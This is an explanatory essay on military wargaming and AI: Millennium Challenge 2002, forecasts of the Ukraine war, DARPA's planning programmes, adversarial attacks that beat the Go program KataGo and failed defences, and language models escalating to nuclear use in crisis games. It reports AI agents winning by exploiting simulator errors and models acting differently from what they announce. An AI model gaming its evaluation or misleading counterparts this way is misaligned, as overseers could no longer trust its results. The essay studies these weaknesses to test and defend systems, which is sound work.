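US Joint Forces Command, which then developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran Millennium Challenge 2002 in July and August of that year. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the experiment took more than two years to prepare and involved over 13,500 service members at 25 locations, with real and computer-simulated forces in the same scenario. Congress had required it, to assess whether a joint task force could carry out "rapid decisive operations", the command's concept for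 winning quickly. The concept relied on what the military called network-centric warfare, in which linked sensors and headquarters give Blue a much better picture of the battle than Red has.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded Red, a state on the Persian Gulf. He avoided Blue's electronic surveillance by using old methods such as motorcycle messengers, according to an encyclopedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. He then struck first. OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail*, relaying a report from the newsletter *Inside the Pentagon*, describes fast patrol boats and converted civilian craft firing cruise missiles at 16 American warships and amphibious vessels as they steamed into the Gulf. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's Aegis air-defence radar, and the whole force sank within a day in the simulation.

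None of the weapons was new. Blue's planners had data on cruise missiles and small boats but had not prepared for the combination that a free-playing human opponent found.

The setup of the exercise partly excuses Blue's losses. According to the wiki entry, the exercise kept Blue's ships out of the busy shipping lanes by placing them on the shore side, much closer to Red than a commander would normally choose. The area was also full of neutral ships and aircraft, which restricted Blue's automated defences. The sinkings were calculated by a model and depended on its assumptions about how many missiles an Aegis ship can stop, and the exercise could not show whether those assumptions were right.

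The command restored the fleet and restarted the exercise. Van Riper had taken part in many joint wargames and expected this, according to OODA Loop. The restart was reasonable, since thousands of people still had parts of the exercise to carry out. He objected to the limits placed on Red afterwards. By his account, the controllers ordered Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and forbade it to shoot at aircraft bringing in Blue's troops.

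*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a declassified report from Red's side dated 12 August 2002, lists limits on Red's free play and warns that they could affect the evaluation of the concepts. A later article in War on the Rocks says Red learned that the results were scripted to make sure the American forces won.

Joint Forces Command gave a different account, which an entry on Internet-in-a-Box summarises. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer said that the command had constrained Van Riper in some parts of the exercise and left him free in others, which allowed particular pieces to go ahead. Captain John Carman, the command's spokesman, said that the game had properly validated all the major concepts. But Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that the command acknowledged in its own review that it had limited free play to give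 Blue a win. The article adds that Blue still did not achieve all its goals.

The two sides therefore agree that the command constrained Red, but disagree about what the command could conclude afterwards. A scripted run can train people and show whether headquarters can pass information to one another, but it cannot show that a concept works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The command refused an unwelcome result more by claiming that the concept had been validated than by refloating the ships. Despite its artificial features, the first run was better evidence than the scripted one of how the concept would fare against a resourceful opponent.

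The episode is weaker evidence about real adversaries. *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2002) reports that the game was set in Iran, but the regime apparently behaved more like Iraq's, and an American general made its decisions. The game showed a weakness in Blue's plan but did not establish whether Iran or Iraq would have exploited it.

### Ukraine in 2022

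Many forecasters expected Russia to perform much better in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine than it did. On 3 February, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, warned that Russia could overrun Ukraine in 72 hours. Tollast (2022) reports in *War games* that Pentagon-sponsored wargames informed part of this prediction. Russia invaded on 24 February and failed to take Kyiv.

In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, Cohen and O'Brien (2024) examined how analysts misjudged the two armies. Western intelligence agencies had detected signs of an attack from late 2021 and made their conclusions public, so the invasion was no surprise. But analysts greatly overestimated Russia's military and gave Ukraine little chance of resisting. In the summary published by CSIS, Cohen and O'Brien say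 that this was no ordinary error and that the experts' certainty was as remarkable as the mistake.

The essay *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong* (2024) points out that many of the prominent analysts were political scientists who followed Russian military affairs. It also argues that too much pessimism can do as much harm as too much optimism. For example, a government that expects a friendly country to collapse within days has little reason to send it heavy weapons.

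A reply in The National Interest, *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), objects that the start, course and end of a war are all inherently hard to predict. This is a fair defence of analysts who were wrong but a poor one of analysts who were certain, because anyone who believes wars are unpredictable should have given a wide range of outcomes.

Earlier games and forecasts erred partly because of the data they relied on. RAND compared the war in Ukraine with its own earlier games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states. The Russian force in Ukraine was less well equipped and trained than expected, and could not do on a large scale what it had done on a small scale in Syria and in the Donbas, the region of eastern Ukraine where fighting began in 2014. Those earlier operations succeeded, but they used small forces with picked units and plenty of time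 to prepare, which made them a poor guide to an invasion by most of an army. Human analysts who extrapolated from them therefore also faced distribution shift.

RAND also warns against basing the next forecast too closely on the war in Ukraine. The Baltic games had often ended in Russian victories, though sometimes hard-fought ones, while Russia's attempt at a short war in Ukraine became a long one. But RAND says it would be unwise to assume that Moscow, once it has rebuilt its forces, will again expect its opponent not to fight.

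The larger surprise in Ukraine was that Russia did familiar things badly and that Ukraine's forces, which many forecasters had barely considered, fought well. Planners who worry about surprise tend to think of clever enemies instead. An AI system that always gives Red competent moves could miss the possibility that Red performs badly, and so could a human player who takes pride in playing Red well.

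### The game played just before the invasion

In the two weeks before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Marine Corps University ran a four-day wargame of the invasion's opening. In *The Wargame Before the War*, Lacey, Barrick and Barrick (2022) compared the game with the first five days of fighting. One of the three had run the game, and the other two had played Russia and Ukraine. The table gives some of the main comparisons.

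| Subject | In the game | In the war, as it appeared on the fifth day |
|---|---|---|
| Russian firepower | Held back in the hope of a quick surrender | Held back, apparently for the same reason |
| First air and missile strikes | Concentrated on Ukraine's air force and air defences | Spread over many kinds of target |
| Russian ground offensive | Began after a period of strikes | Began at the same time as the strikes |
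| Ukraine's air force | Virtually wiped out by the third day | Reportedly still flying more than 30 sorties a day |
| Kharkiv | Ukraine sent three brigades out of the city to counterattack | Ukraine kept its forces in the city and held it |
| Advance from Crimea | Russia's fastest | Russia's fastest |

The wargame matched Russian intentions impressively well. The Russian player gambled that the government in Kyiv would collapse, instead of launching the overwhelming bombardment most observers had expected. The player even spared Ukraine's four regional headquarters so that they could pass on the order to surrender. Lacey and colleagues thought the Kremlin had reasoned in much the same way.

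The game was less accurate about Russian military ability. In the game, Russia lost 30 to 40 aircraft but gained control of the air, because the players representing Russia aimed every early strike at that goal. The real Russian strikes were too scattered to achieve it. The players understood what Moscow wanted but pursued it more competently than the Russian armed forces did, which is similar to the mistake RAND found in its Baltic games.

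The scoring was generous. Lacey and colleagues say that almost everything in the war's first days either happened in the game or came up in the players' discussions, but four days of discussion can cover many possibilities. For Kharkiv, they compare Ukraine's decision with their review after the game, which concluded that the brigades should have stayed in the city. The Ukrainian player's move in the game did not match that decision. Reliable facts were also not yet available on the war's fifth day. The article reports that Ukraine had retaken Kherson, but Russia captured the city that same week.

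The game did not resolve the question that Milley and others got wrong, because it stopped after three days of simulated fighting, with the defences north of Kyiv under heavy pressure but unbroken. The 2 March article said Ukraine might hold out for weeks or months, but predicted that the Russian army would absorb its early lessons and renew its advance. It also urged great caution in using wargames for prediction. The team reopened the game in the war's second month, and *Wargaming a Long War*, their article for the Modern War Institute, called the original "remarkably prescient". The new game focused particularly on national resistance in a Russian-occupied Ukraine.

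### Why famous cases give no success rate

People remember these cases because each contains a striking hit or miss. The same is true of the story that a Japanese wargame predicted defeat at Midway in 1942. According to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), the story depends on one eyewitness, the naval aviator Fuchida Mitsuo, who wrote about it many years later. He recalled that Admiral Ugaki, who oversaw the game, mainly wanted its results to confirm the plan. His account may be true, but few people would have repeated it if Japan had won.

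A collection of famous predictions would leave out less dramatic games, although these can show how games usually work. In *Ukraine War Game Reflection*, Kenwick (2024) describes playing one at the University of Pennsylvania about the early phase of the Russian invasion. The designers centred it on a limited Russian strike, which American policymakers were worried about at the time. Kenwick found that these built-in assumptions largely determined the most likely outcomes.

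Remembered examples cannot show how often wargames predicted what happened. If armed forces had played 1,000 games about possible wars, and writers remembered ten that came true and ten that failed, the true success rate could be anywhere from 1 to 99 per cent. To estimate it, a researcher would need a full list of the games, a record of what each predicted before the events, and a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as a match. Nobody has a full list. Hanley notes that defence institutions have few incentives to share the details and outcomes of their games, and Friedman found that some interwar games have not survived.

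By the time of its webinar in March 2026, the Hoover Institution had acquired more than 3,000 items on wargaming and put 600 or 700 of them online. It has also digitised many Naval War College games from about 1885 to 1945, so researchers can now search them for failed predictions as well as those that Nimitz remembered.

Even with a complete archive, counting only the predictions that came true would make some of the best games look unsuccessful. The warning from the 1933 Big Game was that the fleet would win its battle and then sink for lack of dry docks. The navy changed the plan, so nobody saw whether the warning was correct. The game would get no credit in such a count, though it may have been the most useful one the college ever ran.

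None of these games or forecasts used machine learning. The mistakes came from human players, analysts and commanders, and from the rules and conventional simulations they used. These cases therefore don't show whether a trained program would have the same blind spots or find moves that none of these people considered.

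## Can AI trained by playing games find new strategies, and can it withstand them?

A program that learns by self-play can find moves that no person has recorded, because its training rewards whatever wins. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, came to play Go, chess and shogi better than any human without studying human games. Military researchers would like AI to find new plans in the same way. Before a battle, a commander's staff have time to work through only a few alternative plans for a mission, which soldiers call courses of action. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) describes a proposed AI assistant that would play millions of simulated games and recommend more plans. Researchers have adapted the commercial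 strategy game StarCraft II to build prototypes.

### DARPA's search for surprising plans

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has a programme for finding such plans, the Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency (SCEPTER). The programme page, DARPA's *SCEPTER*, sets the goal of machine-generated strategies that can compete with human planning, as judged in simulators the military already trusts. Up to 10,000 software agents per scenario explore a simplified model of the war at 10,000 to 100,000 times real speed, so a month of fighting takes between 26 seconds and a little over four minutes. A few of the best plans then go into a slower, more detailed simulator, and people review them.

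Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* (2023) describes three organisations that DARPA hired to try different methods. Charles River Analytics combines experts' rules of thumb with machine learning. Parallax Advanced Research asks experts to draw flowcharts of events and possible responses, then uses software to search for good routes through them. A retired Air Force master sergeant drew a flowchart with almost a thousand events. BAE Systems runs existing military simulators many times and trains a faster, simplified copy on their output.

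All of these methods rely partly on human experience. Parallax's software may find a route through the flowchart that its author never noticed, but it cannot use an event that the author left out. Letting people narrow the search is practical because a commander's options have no clear limit, whereas a chess program chooses only from the legal moves. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), which tested a system for evaluating and generating tactical plans, found that learning by trial and error alone took too long. Its most promising remedy was to combine trial and error with imitation of examples, which speeds up learning but makes the system rely partly on past experience again.

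DARPA's page gives no example of a plan that SCEPTER has found and no results from the trusted simulators. Secrecy may be the reason, since Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that DARPA planned two phases over three years and would classify the second. BAE later received a $12 million contract for that phase, according to the magazine's *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning*. DARPA evidently thought the work worth continuing, but the contract is poor evidence that the plans are good. When Breaking Defense asked how DARPA would judge the three methods, the programme manager, Aaron Kofford, said military planners would look at the output and say whether it was useful.

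DARPA's *DISCORD* (2026) describes a newer programme that seeks a portfolio of diverse strategies instead of one best plan. DARPA invited proposals in May 2026. One reason to want several plans is that an enemy who can predict the best one can prepare for it.

### Plans that beat the simulator

A surprising plan may win because it exploits a mistake in the simulator. Suppose a simulator of the strait saves computing time by checking the escorts' radar only once every ten minutes. Red's program could learn to hide its patrol boats behind an island at each check and race them across open water in between. In the simulator, the boats would reach the convoy undetected every time. A real radar sweeps the sea every few seconds, so real escorts would detect the boats and sink them.

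The learning procedure cannot distinguish this trick from a real weakness in Blue's defences, because both raise Red's score. A longer search makes the problem worse. Suppose that every plan would really work half the time, but the simulator's estimates of their success have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the best-looking of ten plans will score about 65 per cent, and the best-looking of 1,000 will score about 82 per cent, although it is no more likely to work.

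SCEPTER's second simulator is a sensible protection against this. It would catch the radar trick if the ten-minute check existed only in the simplified model, but it would miss any mistake that both models share. BAE's method makes shared mistakes likely because the fast model learns from the slow one's output. BAE's Marco Pravia told Breaking Defense that human experts must judge which details the fast model can safely leave out.

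When a plan looks strange, human reviewers need to find out why it works. If they reject whatever departs from experience, they will throw out the discoveries they wanted, but if they trust the simulator, they may approve a plan that depends on its errors. In the strait, a reviewer who traced the boats' route would soon ask why the radar never detected them. The sinking of Blue's fleet in Millennium Challenge 2002 raised a similar question about the model's missile defences.

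Finding a simulator's mistakes can also be useful in itself. In 2020 DARPA launched Gamebreaker, which used AI systems to look for imbalances and exploitable rules in commercial games such as StarCraft II and Command: Modern Operations, according to *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026). DARPA hoped this would uncover strategies that human commanders might overlook. A sponsor could use the same method to repair a simulator before trusting the plans it produces.

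### Exploitability

Even if the simulator is accurate, a strategy that has won many games may lose badly to an opponent it has not faced. For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, playing rock 50 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. The winner of each round takes one point from the loser, and a draw scores nothing.

| Opponent always plays | Player wins | Player loses | Average result per round |
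|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | 50% | 30% | +0.2 |
| Rock | 30% | 20% | +0.1 |
| Paper | 20% | 50% | −0.3 |

After 1,000 rounds against an opponent who always plays scissors, the player would be about 200 points ahead. That record would be accurate, but no one could tell from it that an opponent who always plays paper could win about 300 points over the next 1,000 rounds.

Exploitability measures this danger as the amount an opponent gains by playing the best possible reply to a fixed strategy, compared with the result when both sides play perfectly. With perfect play, rock-paper-scissors is worth zero to each side. The best reply to the strategy in the table is to always play paper, which wins 0.3 a round on average, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.3. A player who chooses each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, because no reply gains anything. But this safe strategy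 only breaks even against the opponent who always plays scissors, while the strategy in the table wins on average.

In a large game, researchers can't calculate the best reply to a program's strategy, so they estimate it. They stop the program from learning any further and train a second program, called an exploiter, solely to beat it. A win for the exploiter reveals a real weakness, but if it loses, a better exploiter might still have won. The method therefore gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the program is.

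*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents for a digital card game, Legends of Code and Magic, were closely matched when they played each other but 28 points apart against opponents trained to exploit them. A good record against other agents is therefore not enough to show that an agent is hard to exploit. Each agent had only one exploiter training run, so luck in training could account for part of the difference.

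More self-play can make an agent less exploitable. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, at several stages of its training. In a small three-player version of the game, exploiters won about 1.0 units a round from an early Solly and still won about 0.25 from later ones.

Small games allow a stricter check if a computer can work out perfect play and compare it with an agent's moves. Perfect play is not known for Go, let alone for a war. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) used this check in Connect Four and Chomp. Agents trained with AlphaZero's method did well overall but kept failing in some positions where only exact play preserves a win.

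### How a poor Go player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search possible continuations, and researchers measure how much it searches in "visits".

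Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen KataGo network from 2022, called the victim. An adversary started by playing at random and learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat the victim, not copy it. When it searched ahead, it used the victim's network to predict the replies. An adversary that loses every game has little to learn from, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, the researchers moved it to a stronger version, and later they let the victim search more.

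The first adversary won by a technicality. It took a small corner of the board and scattered a few doomed stones through KataGo's much larger territory. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo was trained on, it got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it, so the adversary won. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9 per cent of these games, and training the adversary had taken only 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The weakness was real under those rules, but a person would have learned almost nothing about good Go from it, much as Red's admirals would learn little from the radar trick.

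Wang and colleagues then forbade the victim to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They repeated the training and got a second adversary, which won by capturing stones. It builds a small group of stones, lets the victim surround it, and then surrounds the victim's ring of stones from the outside. The victim has many chances to save the ring, most simply by capturing the small group inside it, but doesn't take them. The victim often estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until one move before it loses the whole ring.

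This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original 2022 KataGo network at 4,096 visits a move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped only a little. At ten million visits a move, which would take more than an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats strong professionals, yet even human amateurs beat the adversary. These results form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. A league table of Go players would put the adversary near the bottom, without showing the threat it posed to KataGo at the top.

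The experiment is also good evidence that learning by play can produce a strategy that people have missed. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the cyclic attack without a computer. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

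### Three defences that failed

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to repair this weakness. They tested each one by training new adversaries against the repaired program. The table gives some of their results, with the original attack for comparison. The last column gives the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it was built from, as a share of the compute used to train the victim.

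| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 KataGo, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separate new adversary | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
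| New architecture | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developer built the first defence by starting a small share of the program's self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. This training began in December 2022, and KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues retrained the attackers, and KataGo lost to a bigger, oblong version of the ring. They also found a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. This "gift" attack produced the 91 per cent in the second row, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

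For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the victim and the adversary in turn over nine rounds. In each round, they trained the victim until it could beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it could win again or reached its training limit. To preserve the victim's skill at ordinary Go, they made 82 per cent of its training games self-play. With a modest amount of search, the victim learned to beat every adversary it had trained against, but the last adversary in the series, which it had not yet trained against, still won 59 per cent of games.

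They then trained a separate adversary that had never played the victims of the earlier rounds, using less than 5 per cent of the compute used to train the defended program. It won 81 per cent of games when the defended program searched 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks trained with little compute much less reliable against a victim with time to search, although the last adversary in the series could still beat it. The defended program was also somewhat weaker in ordinary play, losing 66 per cent of its games to the undefended 2022 network from which its training had begun.

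The third defence tested an explanation of the weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of neural network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and then combines them, might learn a test for safe groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program reached the level of top human players, but it lost 78 per cent of games to an adapted cyclic adversary. The compute figure for this attack is high because the new program had much less training than KataGo, so the result is weak evidence about how much compute an attack needs. It is strong evidence, however, against the idea that the older network design caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since training only against an opponent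 that plays the same way gives a program little incentive to explore positions that both misjudge.

Ju and colleagues have since built a network that alternates the two kinds of layer, and it did better against the known attack. In tests on 24 games from the original cyclic adversary, the measured chance of a successful attack was 24 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for a standard network. But those games came from an attack on KataGo, not from an adversary trained against the new network. KataGo's first defence had also looked strong against the old adversary, before the attackers retrained it.

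Tseng and colleagues find some cause for hope in their failures. In the arms race between attack and defence, defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, while finding attacks took 18 times as much. If researchers could generate a large variety of attacks with less compute, a program might eventually learn to resist them all.

### Training against a growing population

Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains against its latest copy may move from rock to paper, to scissors, and back to rock, because it no longer plays the opponents that beat its earlier strategies. To prevent this, some training methods keep a population of opponents.

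Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017, avoids this by keeping every strategy it has found. It works in repeated steps:

1. Play all the strategies in the population against one another and record the average results.
2. Work out the best mixture of them, meaning how often to use each so that no other member of the population can gain.
3. Train a new strategy to beat that mixture.
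4. Add the new strategy to the population and start again.

Suppose the population starts with a player who always chooses rock. Training against it produces paper. Paper beats rock, so the best mixture of the two is paper alone, and training against that produces scissors. With all three in the population, the best mixture uses each a third of the time, and no new strategy can exploit it.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, used a related method called a league. The league kept older versions of the main agents as opponents and also trained agents called exploiters to find weaknesses in the current ones. The main agents then trained against the strategies the exploiters had found. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaStar began its training with recordings of human games.

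*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares such methods in a two-player fighting game, again by freezing each trained agent and training an exploiter to beat it. When two agents had simply learned side by side, the exploiter won 96 per cent of its games against one and 91 per cent against the other. League training and PSRO produced agents that were harder to exploit. These agents defended themselves when people attacked, but human players could still beat them fairly consistently by staying defensive and timing low kicks well.

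Low kicks are an ordinary strategy and were available throughout training. They show the main gap in a population method, which is that the population contains only the strategies its training procedure happened to find. Rock-paper-scissors has three moves, so three steps are enough to cover it. Go and military campaigns have too many strategies to list, and step 3 finds a good reply to the mixture, but not always the best one. The nine-round defence of KataGo had the same gap. Its final victim could beat all the earlier adversaries but lost to a new one trained with little compute. Tseng and colleagues name PSRO as a possible route to a safer Go program, but they did not test it. A population also cannot include an action that the simulator leaves out, such as a raid on fuel.

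### From the board to the battlefield

The conditions in Go favoured KataGo, the program under attack. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. KataGo was also far better than any human. If a program with these advantages has weaknesses that a modest effort can uncover, a military planning system probably does too, because it must cope with hidden forces and deception, and its simulator only approximates the war.

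AI players can also do badly when the rules change during play. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary learned which of a trained player's options to remove, somewhat as an enemy might jam a radio or destroy a bridge. Players trained by self-play had heavier losses than those trained against a fixed opponent. In one test, training with options removed at random reduced the average loss only from 2.45 to 1.82. Some of this loss would occur however well a player was trained, because having fewer options is a handicap.

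KataGo's attackers, however, had advantages that an enemy may lack. They could run KataGo's network on any position, and they played a very large number of games against a program that never changed. Red would rarely have a copy of Blue's planning system, and it might get only one chance to use what it learned. Bad weather or a late convoy could also disrupt a plan that depends on exact timing.

Secrecy protects a system less than this suggests. Wang and colleagues found that the cyclic adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without any retraining. Those rates are low, but people who understood the method did much better, beating both programs and several others without computer help. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop a method on an open system and transfer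 it to a closed one. An enemy would not need Blue's own software if Blue had trained it in a common way and a similar system was on sale.

An experienced person watching the machine may be a better defence. An amateur Go player can see how to escape the cyclic attack, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that a person who took over at the right moment would avoid the losing mistake almost every time. In a campaign, though, the staff would have to recognise that moment without being told, which is hardest when they have adopted the machine's plan because no human would have thought of it.

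For wargames, the more immediate danger is that Blue's players discover a weakness in a machine-played Red. They might win repeatedly with a trick that no real enemy would fall for, and the sponsor would take those wins as evidence for Blue's plan. Before relying on such results, the sponsor can stop Red from learning further, train another AI (an exploiter) to beat it as Blue, and have experts study how the exploiter wins. The experts would then need to decide whether the real adversary shares each weakness or whether it comes from Red's training or the simulator.

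A report of such a test should state how much compute the exploiter used and how much search Red was allowed, because the same adversary beat the defended KataGo in 81 per cent of games at one setting and 4 per cent at another. The original cyclic adversary took as much computing as one graphics processor does in about 2,200 days, but it found a weakness that three years of ordinary play by enthusiasts and professionals had not exposed.

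## Do language models behave like the adversaries they are asked to play?

A language model can play Red without a simulator or a list of legal moves, but its play is harder to check than that of a Go program, which can be judged by whether it wins. When a model plays Russia in a hypothetical crisis, researchers can't compare its choices with what the Kremlin would have done. They have instead compared models with human players, with one another, and with experts' opinions of how a country behaves.

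### Simulated teams and expert teams

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of language models with human players. It is now mainly of historical interest because it used OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and each team advised the American president over two moves. In the scenario, a US carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The 21 possible actions included holding fire, firing on the vessels and calling up reserves. Between the moves, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews.

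The researchers gave the same material to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each simulated game, a single model wrote a discussion among six imaginary experts and then stated the team's decision. They ran each set-up 80 times. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the real experts did, while the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts on 10 and 9. A match means only that the test found no significant difference, and 48 human games are too few to reveal small differences.

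Oddly, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. The priorities did not have this effect on the other two models. Longer imaginary discussions made all three models more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the teams.

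The imaginary experts made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when the prompt told them to. Lamparth and colleagues then described a team's members as all strict pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant change in any model's decisions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to play a particular adversary, because adversaries differ largely in character. The models may have done badly partly because each had to play six people at once.

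All the simulated teams advised the American side, while China's behaviour followed a script. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could stand in for American experts, but did not test whether it could play the adversary.

### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play both sides of a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) led two invented states that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had far more nuclear warheads and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

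On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options. The models saw a description of each option but not the numerical value Payne had assigned to it.

| Value | Number of options | What they include |
|---|---|---|
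| −95 to −5 | 8 | Concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | 1 | Returning all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Diplomatic protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear warnings, deployments, tests and threats |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | Nuclear strikes short of full nuclear war |
| 850 and 950 | 2 | Threats of a strategic nuclear attack |
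| 1000 | 1 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side with the higher-valued action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two values, and a five-point lead ended the game. Actions valued at 125 or above also carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which moved the action up by one to three options. The opponent saw the result but did not know it was an accident.

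Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run for 40. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

The numbers are small, but if the deadline had made no difference, there would have been only about a 3 per cent chance of all six of GPT-5.2's wins falling in its eight deadline games. GPT-5.2 also escalated further with a deadline. Its typical peak was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 with one.

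Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the two effects. The wording of those scenarios strongly encouraged escalation. In one, both players were told that success required decisive nuclear action before the opponent was ready. According to another, the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, but a government facing destruction had to consider every option. A model that turned to nuclear weapons in these games may have been responding to the wording as much as to the deadline.

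The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight concessions. The most accommodating action they chose was to return all forces to their original positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of their decisions. The scoring partly explains the lack of concessions, because a side that conceded lost ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Nuclear pressure seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the actions at 125 or above, so a Blue team that practised against these models might conclude that nuclear threats hardly ever work.

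One leader was cautious and concerned about his image, and the other was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Payne reports that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. The pacifists and sociopaths similarly did not behave differently, but in Payne's study the assigned character did appear in the models' private reasoning. When Claude played the unpredictable leader, for example, it wrote about exploiting its reputation for unpredictability.

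The language models also made an error seen in fitted combat models. In one game with a 20-turn deadline, GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced. On turn 19, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident turned them into full nuclear war. Gemini had extrapolated from 18 turns in which GPT-5.2 could still wait, but GPT-5.2 acted differently near the deadline.

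### What the 95 per cent figure counts

Payne's most widely repeated result is that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games, or 20 out of 21. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

A game counted if any action reached 450, the value of a tactical nuclear strike. But the threats at 850 and 950 are also above 450, so a game could count even if nobody had fired a nuclear weapon. An accident could also raise a lesser action above 450, so a player who meant only to move nuclear weapons forward, at 175, could end up launching a strike.

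Including threats seems to have a limited effect. By Payne's count, the models made three strategic threats before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Even if all three occurred in separate games that never went on to a strike, nuclear use would still have occurred in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent. Accidents could lower the figure for deliberate use further. Two of the three instances of full nuclear war were accidents, both by GPT-5.2, and Gemini chose the third.

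### Changing the goal and the format

The War on the Rocks article that sets out the case for machine players also describes a test of whether nuclear use was as common in another game. The AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. They wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and at first they set their own goals.

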